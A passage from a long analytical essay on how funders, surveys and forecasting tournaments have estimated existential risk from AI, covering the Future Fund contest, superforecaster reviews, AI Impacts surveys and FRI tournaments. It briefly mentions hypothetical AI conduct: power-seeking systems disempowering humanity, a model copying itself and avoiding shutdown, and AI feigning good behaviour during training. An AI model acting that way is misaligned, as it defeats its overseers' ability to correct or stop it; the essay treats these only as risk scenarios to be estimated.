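A more basic complaint was that the contest offered no prize for showing that the fund had asked the wrong question. Beckstead had suggested that the fund might be right about AI in general but should perhaps be working on "entirely different aspects of the problem", and a commenter pointed out that a convincing argument for this would not win. The commenter thought it would be very hard to move the 15% to 1.5%, but much easier to change the fund's estimate of what it would cost to make AI systems reliably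 pursue the goals people intend. A tenfold change in either would have the same effect on the value of a grant. Beckstead answered that the fund had started with something it could communicate and "judge relatively cleanly". This is unusually direct evidence that the fund chose its question partly because the answers would be easy to grade.

The contest was due to close on 23 December. In November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, told entrants the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

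### How entrants fitted their answers to the terms

Trevor Klee, a blogger, entered an essay on why AGI would probably not arrive by 2043. He expected either an accident like the one at Three Mile Island or military involvement to interrupt its development. An FTX Foundation employee, commenting as an ordinary reader, summarised this as an argument for cutting Beckstead's 20% to below 2%. The employee calculated that this would follow if such an interruption were 95% likely and had a 95% chance of preventing AGI by 2043, since 20% × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) is just under 2%. Klee accepted the summary but said that he had assumed the rest of Beckstead's reasoning for the post and didn't agree with it overall, so the 2% was a correction to Beckstead's estimate rather than Klee's own forecast.

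Klee also questioned how anyone could put an exact probability on AGI by 2043. Beckstead replied that he was asking for something like "thoughtfully explaining your bets", as an investor might when valuing a start-up with no revenue, and did not consider it science. Klee thought the fund should instead pay 20 postdoctoral researchers to spend six months setting out people's assumptions in a form that others could reproduce. He said he would have written his essay for nothing, or for a far smaller prize, but that the researchers' harder work needed funding. Beckstead doubted that 20 researchers could give the subject a solid basis in that time.

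The format had a clearer effect on another entry. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates searched two online forums for models that gave a probability to every step towards an AI catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that kept its structure. Bates used that structure too, and noted that the contest announcement had singled it out as an example of best practice. The numbers came from a survey of 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Their average answer for the whole risk was 23.2%, and multiplying their average answers for the separate steps gave 18.7%. But Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, low enough to win the $1.5 million if it had persuaded the fund.

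The gap comes from how uncertainty is treated. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The four combinations give risks of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Three of the four are below 10%, so the risk is probably low, and Bates makes the same point about AI. But fair betting odds depend on the average of the four, which is 25%. Beckstead had asked for fair betting odds, so the 1.6% seems to be an estimate of something slightly different.

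### The superforecasters' review

The Future Fund had also initiated a superforecaster review of Carlsmith's report. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and gave the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. a $231,000 contract. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The superforecasters first worked alone on a survey similar to one that earlier reviewers of the report had completed. They then discussed the questions as a team on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their judgments. In May 2023 the team could revise their answers one last time. The figures below are medians of the final forecasts.

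| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

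The product of the superforecasters' estimates for the first three premises is twice Carlsmith's, while their product for the last three is about a fiftieth of his. They expected powerful systems that would be hard to control, but thought people would nearly always contain the damage.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. The gap may come only from the arithmetic, since a median of products doesn't have to equal the product of medians, but it is also what one would expect if dividing an argument into stages lowers the total. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Apart from the deadline, this is close to the question to which the Future Fund had assigned 15% and offered $500,000 for an argument that lowered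 its estimate to 7%.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. He saw less reason to defer on the last premise, which seemed to him largely a matter of ethics. He conceded, however, that since higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, their lower numbers should make him somewhat less worried.

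### The 2023 contest

Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a replacement for the Future Fund's competition, partly so that people who had started entries wouldn't waste their work. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) launched it in March with $225,000 for six winners. They kept the questions about AGI by 2043 and about existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, but dropped the numerical thresholds. Open Philanthropy would judge essays by how much they informed a staff panel's thinking.

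*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries and two first prizes of $50,000 each. One went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to an essay arguing that human evolution gives no evidence for a well-known scenario of sudden danger from AI. Other winners put the chance of AI systems that feign good behaviour during training at under 1%, or argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Bates received $25,000. At least five of the six winning essays gave reasons for less worry or longer timelines, though the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a view they rejected.

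Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) for its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters were less worried about AI than the specialists were. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, which ended in October 2022. That December, it recommended two grants to FRI totalling $6.3 million over three years, too late to affect the forecasts. The hope of winning those grants might have had some influence, but an institute trying to please this funder would have been unlikely to contradict it.

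Open Philanthropy paid for a review that put the risk at a fifth of the original estimate by its own analyst, and for prize essays that mostly argued against its worries. Funding these challenges doesn't show that Open Philanthropy accepted them, and Schukraft's announcement gives no revised probability for either contest question.

The funders had more influence over the question and its form. Both contests were about the same two events, and the superforecasters and Bates both worked through versions of Carlsmith's premises. This made sense because the probabilities mattered to how much the funders gave to AI safety, and a shared set of premises shows where people disagree, which their final probabilities alone would not. But neither contest covered how much a grant would reduce the risk.

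The terms probably also affected who entered. The Future Fund had hoped to hear from experts who considered speculation about AI too silly to engage with. One reader of its announcement, who strongly objected to the research behind the fund's views, explained that such people might stay away because the further a critic's views are from the judges', the more work an entry takes and the less likely it is to succeed. The challenge that Open Philanthropy rated most highly came from a tournament that neither contest had prompted.

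### The dispute over forecasting grants

In spring 2026, Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that forecasting work had brought little benefit. He estimated that funders within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had granted nearly $100 million for it. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, so he could expect to gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

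Abramovitch's total is rough. He took it from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets, and he agreed to correct the essay after the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, denied having received millions. The total covers much more than estimates of AI risk, including public forecasting websites and a programming language. The superforecaster review, the 2023 prizes and the $6.3 million for FRI add up to about $6.8 million.

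Abramovitch's main complaint is that forecasters started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it. Animal welfare campaigners can point to hens that no longer live in cages, and malaria charities can point to lives saved, but he could find no comparable case of a forecast leading to a demonstrably better decision. He argued that if forecasts were so useful, funders would spend most of their forecasting money on answers to important questions, but much of it had gone to platforms and tools. He suspected that grant-makers kept funding forecasting because it had become part of their culture. In a later exchange, he explained that he mainly meant forecasting in Tetlock's style, which combines many people's judgments into a number.

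In *Comment on “Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It”*, FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, replied that the institute had influenced AI companies' safety policies and completed research that Coefficient Giving commissioned for its grant decisions, but that most of the details were confidential. He could describe one case publicly. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI systems to reach the top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and progress on those tests turned out not to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. According to Rosenberg, this helped inspire the foundation's call for proposals for better tests. The forecasts that influenced this decision were about test scores, not the probability of extinction.

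Rosenberg shared some of the criticisms. He said that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI's progress on such tests, and that forecasters still struggled to tailor their estimates of a policy's effects to what decision-makers need. The underestimates may be a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but they are a weaker reason to doubt their review of Carlsmith's report, because there they gave powerful AI systems a higher probability than he did and were more optimistic only about what would happen next.

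Some readers judged the forecasts by their conclusions. One called the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction in the tournament "ludicrous" and feared that FRI's advice had made companies' policies worse. An employee of the charity Founders Pledge, who had investigated a forecasting grant, was more sympathetic. He knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. Most of the people he interviewed valued the process more than the number, because it made colleagues write useful questions and state their disagreements openly.

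Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, before Abramovitch published his essay. A commenter put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Coefficient Giving has continued to make important forecasting grants through other programmes, including one for AI, and these will presumably compare forecasting with other ways of reducing AI risk. Rosenberg said that FRI mostly shares its confidential case studies with its funders and lets them assess the value. Outsiders have little evidence for judging that value, and a foundation that commissions an estimate may also decide whether it was useful.

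## What do surveys of AI researchers measure?

Open Philanthropy has also helped pay for surveys of AI researchers in general, including the many who seldom think about AI risk. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Reporters usually quote one figure from it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a series of headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

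### How AI Impacts finds its respondents

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The pool for the first edition was 1,634 researchers, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the next two editions.

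| Edition | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | about 21.5% |
| 2022 | a random half of 2021 authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | all 2022 authors it could reach from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |

The most recent edition of AI Impacts' survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, had fewer respondents than the one before. It sums up its results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

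In 2023 the team tested payment before the full survey by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses it had collected and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. AI Impacts let most people take the money as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. The team estimates that the median respondent spent 16 minutes on the survey.

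The Survival and Flourishing Fund shared the costs with Open Philanthropy, and the paper's long acknowledgements include Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to the suspicion that the survey was designed to please its funders. She writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it. The team also preregistered its 2023 analysis plan and published the anonymised answers. Tom Adamczewski has since analysed those answers again in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with code that anyone can use.

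These precautions make it hard to doctor the results. They do less to prevent bias in the choice of questions, and a project whose funders worry about extinction is presumably more likely to ask about it. A reporter could have used the same 2023 survey to write a headline about false information, such as deepfakes. About half of the respondents rated 11 possible harms from AI, and false information ranked highest, with 86% considering it a substantial or extreme concern.

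### Four questions about disaster

The 2016 edition had a single question about very bad outcomes, and AI Impacts has kept it since. Respondents assume "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide a total probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

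The team added two more direct questions in 2022 and a third in 2023. All three concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent gets one at random. The means for these questions come from the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Outcome that respondents judged in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
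|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

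It is correct to report both that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% and that 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question, put it at 10% or more. On the general question, 42% of respondents answered below 5%, about 20% gave 5% or a little more, and 38% gave at least 10%.

People like round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median tends to jump from one to the other. When the question was about AI advances at any time, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. When it was about losing control of AI, 51% did, and this four-point difference doubled the median to 10%.

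Because respondents round their answers, the median can stay the same while opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to the general question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who answered at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. Some of that stability comes from rounding, though Grace takes it as a sign that the finding is robust.

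The answers about losing control are also illogical. Extinction because humans can't control AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the spread of the answers implies a standard error of about 1.2 points for that gap. The gap was in the same direction in 2022, with 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances overall. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to picture. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the three questions "mostly consistent", which is fair if the aim is only to tell whether researchers have in mind something like 10% or 0.1%.

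### Two ways to ask for a date

Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when machines will match people. The team asked a random half of the respondents how likely machines were to reach a milestone within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. It asked the other half how many years it would take for that likelihood to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It then fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average reached 50%.

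Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, in 2057. Those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away, in 2040. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, and nobody knows which version is more accurate. Perhaps respondents asked for the year of a 90% chance infer that the chance will get that high fairly soon, while those given a list of years can write a low probability beside each one.

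Forecasts also depend on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

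The two sets of questions differed in other ways. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, which has exceeded 60 years in every edition they report.

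"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" highlights how much earlier its forecasts are than those from 2022, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. Both shifts are smaller than the 69-year gap between the survey's own forecasts for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116). A legislator who wants to act quickly can quote 2047, an opponent can quote 2116, and both can truthfully attribute the date to a survey of thousands of AI researchers.

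### The researchers who did not reply

About 85% of the researchers who received the 2023 invitation did not answer any questions. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the published figures are too high, by an amount that depends on how much more likely they were. Suppose researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as others to take part. They gave 47% of the answers to the first of the direct questions, but in the whole profession there would be 23.5 of them for every 53 others, or 31%. The median is more sensitive to this bias. On the general question, 58% of respondents put the risk at 5% or more, but if such people were only about 1.4 times as likely as others to take part, the median for the profession would be below 5%.

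The team tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Recipients could still have followed the links to earlier editions or recognised the names. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts argues that if the subject of extinction put many researchers off, more of them would have quit when they came to it.

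The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't replied. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The industry gap probably matters little, because respondents from industry and academia gave the same median estimate, 5%. Correcting for region would raise the estimate slightly, since the median was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those from Europe and North America.

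Grace's best check was to exclude everyone who had given even moderate thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The remaining respondents had talked about the subject a few times at most, and their median was still 5%. People who have hardly thought about AI risk are unlikely to have joined the survey because they fear it, so committed worriers can't be the source of the headline figure. But so many respondents answered exactly 5% that two groups could have the same median and still hold rather different opinions.

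Grace accepts that some bias probably remains, and suggests offering a few researchers much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents answer differently. A larger sample wouldn't remove this bias. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than the 2023 edition but, according to Grace, a response rate of only 4%.

### Builders as forecasters

Machine-learning researchers know a good deal about how fast neural networks are improving. But the probability of extinction also depends on what governments, companies and criminals will do with them, and researchers have no special knowledge of that. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and treat both the effects of question wording and the wide disagreement among respondents as signs that the estimates are inaccurate. They still think researchers' familiarity with the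 technology makes their guesses useful alongside other evidence.

The whole survey took sixteen minutes, which can't have left much time for the question about extinction. Some respondents were plainly hurrying or confused. Of the roughly 2,750 who answered questions about dates, about 200 said machines were less likely to have reached a milestone by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The team discarded those answers, but nobody can identify a careless answer about extinction, because it is a single number between 0 and 100 with nothing to contradict it.

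Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The team uses this figure to show that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. It also means most of the estimates came from people with no particular interest in the subject. On the direct questions, the median estimate was 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. This may be because thinking about the subject makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried think about it more.

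Some critics suspect that people who answer "5%" often mean only "very unlikely". The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included a survey of college graduates. Some of the graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual format.

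Grace replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% but wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many others wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were also misstated tiny numbers. She adds that people who have thought more about the subject, and have presumably come across other rare events, give slightly higher figures. These are good replies, but AI researchers have not been shown the lightning examples. Showing them to a random half of the next sample would cost little and would test the objection directly.

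### Surveys by other teams

Other surveys, several of which Grace and colleagues review, also find a worried minority, though its size depends on the question. In 2019 another team put the general question about outcomes to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences as in 2016, and 524 took part. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, less than half the figure in any AI Impacts edition up to 2023. In 2022, 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

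In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. These results seem much more positive than those of the other surveys, but they don't necessarily conflict. In the AI Impacts survey of the same year, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

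*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it can't represent the profession, but the split suggests that a survey's result could depend on how many of its respondents work at the leading companies. People in industry were the least inclined to respond to AI Impacts.

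Opinion may also have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions are too different for a proper comparison. Both measure views on the pace of development rather than the probability of disaster, although a legislator may find those views more useful.

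The survey of a Harvard audience and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* both reuse AI Impacts' question. This makes it easier to compare groups, but it also repeats the question's faults. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers two quite different fates, and Grace suspects that many respondents have the second in mind. If so, many of them never made the estimate reported in headlines about wiping out humanity.

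### From opinions to a probability

Grace defends the survey mainly as a way to test a claim people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The estimates don't have to be accurate for this test to work. Even if every researcher who ignored the 2023 invitation thought the risk was zero, about 7% of the researchers it reached would still put the risk at 10% or more, so the claim is false.

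Respondents disagreed widely about the size of the risk. On the first of the direct questions, at least a quarter answered 5% or less and about a quarter answered 20% or more, so many of them must be badly wrong. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many poor guesses can still be a good one. That works when some guesses are too high and others too low, so that the errors cancel out, as they may when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. AI researchers have read many of the same arguments and seen many of the same published figures, so their guesses may well be wrong in the same direction.

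The average also depends on which question is used. Nearly everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered both the general question and one of the three direct ones. The mean was 9% on the general question and about 17% on the three direct questions pooled. If anything, the general question should have produced the higher figure, because it was conditional on high-level machine intelligence arriving. But it required respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably left less for the worst one. A funder who multiplied the probability by the number of lives at stake would get nearly twice as large a result from the direct questions, and surveying more researchers would not settle which figure to use.

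## Why do superforecasters and AI experts disagree about the risk?

The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey spent 16 minutes on it, while participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four months. Tournament participants debated one another and could earn money for arguing well. The institute ran the tournament partly to find out whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade one another.

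The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Only about 30 of the experts were AI experts. Some pages reverse the counts of superforecasters and experts, including a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, but that summary lists answers from 88 superforecasters on AI risk, so there must have been more than 80.

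Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to engage with each other. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, in more than five million words.

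FRI paid cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful, and set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. A bonus for being right about 2100 would motivate hardly anyone, so for distant questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which paid people for predicting one another's forecasts.

| Median probability | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
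| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The experts' estimates for 2100 are about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Their estimate for extinction by 2030 is 200 times as high, so the groups disagree most, proportionally, about the near future.

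The two groups agreed on the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as an asteroid, which both put at about 0.004%. For extinction through nuclear war, the specialists gave 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%. Karger had wondered whether experts simply give higher numbers for every unlikely disaster. The agreement on natural causes suggests that they don't, at least where both groups can count past events in the historical record.

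### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Any of the three answers could therefore become stable once everyone gives it, because a forecaster who switches alone loses the prize.

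The solution is to include someone who always works hard. If Bob and Charlie know this person is in the group and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, they do best by working hard too. In the practical version, each forecaster's prize shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

This arrangement could pull answers together without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a forecaster privately believes the chance of extinction is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 3%. If that expectation is right, answering 20% would give an error of 17 percentage points, or 289 when squared, and answering 3% would give no error. If everyone reasons this way, the answers will gather around whatever people take to be the usual view, and a well-known published figure would be an obvious choice.

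Karger and colleagues discuss this danger and a related one, that forecasters will ignore evidence they think the other team hasn't seen. They recommend forming large teams of people who have strong records and whom others expect to be accurate. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

The experimental support for reciprocal scoring is encouraging but narrow. Researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them questions that would soon have answers. They paid one group for accuracy and another for predicting what superforecasters would say. These two groups did about equally well, and better than the third, which had no such incentive. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that this set-up was closer to a related method than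 to true reciprocal scoring, and that nobody yet knows how well the results carry over to other settings.

In the tournament, FRI asked people for their own beliefs and, separately, for their predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. It paid only for the predictions. The table shows medians of the unpaid beliefs, so reciprocal scoring gave people no direct reward for moving those beliefs towards the crowd or for getting them right.

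In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores, who predicted others' forecasts more accurately, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were just five people. This would suggest that better forecasters of the distant future see less risk, but only if skill at predicting other people's forecasts indicates skill at forecasting the distant future.

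Superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Familiarity could explain this, since Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Anyone who assumes that other people roughly share their opinion will also score well if the opinion is common and badly if it is rare, so the score partly measures how common a person's views are.

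### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, but the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger gives little importance to the change, which could also have come from the news during those months. During the tournament, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, which makes any shift between stages harder to interpret.

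Some of the arguments were poor. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Participants commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also complained about the format. One remembered that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details, and another had wanted calls instead of written comments.

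Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that a deeper cause is people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding may not reflect this bias, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come from machines that don't exist yet would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones.

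### The 2023 follow-up

One criticism of the tournament was that participants had too many subjects to cover to study AI in depth. So in April and May 2023 FRI brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

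The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This closed about a fifth of the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so the remaining gap does not measure how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are.

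The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Weighted by that 1% chance, the tenfold increase comes to only 0.009 percentage points (0.01 × 0.9).

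Resolving one of the top cruxes would, on average, close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. FRI notes that probably no question could be counted on to close most of the gap, because people who knew of it would already disagree less. Several cruxes together might have a larger effect, but the project could not measure this. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. If so, they treat one another's numbers as evidence, and a published estimate can affect later ones even among people who have studied the subject for weeks.

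Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

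### The dystopia that nobody could define

A forecast needs resolution criteria. Matthews (2024) explains in Vox that the follow-up counted only extinction and unrecoverable collapse as existential catastrophes. It defined collapse as the world's population falling below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The usual definition of existential catastrophe also covers a permanent dystopia, in which people survive but lose any chance of a good future. The researchers left this out, apparently because they could not write workable criteria for it. A population can be counted, at least in principle, but a rule for dystopia would have to specify how much freedom or happiness people must lose, who decides, and how anyone could tell that the loss was permanent.

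This narrower definition excludes a future in which eight billion people live comfortably under AI systems they can never remove from power. Some people who worry about AI think that is one of the more likely disasters, so their answers to FRI's question will understate how worried they are. Carlsmith's 5% covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with the follow-up's 0.12% or 20%.

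FRI also asked both groups for the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a very large fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, much closer than their initial estimates, which had differed by a factor of 250. But the question both extended the deadline and widened the outcome, so the answers don't show which change brought the groups together.

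### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute that September, reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend.

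On AI, both groups expected too little. The percentages below are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

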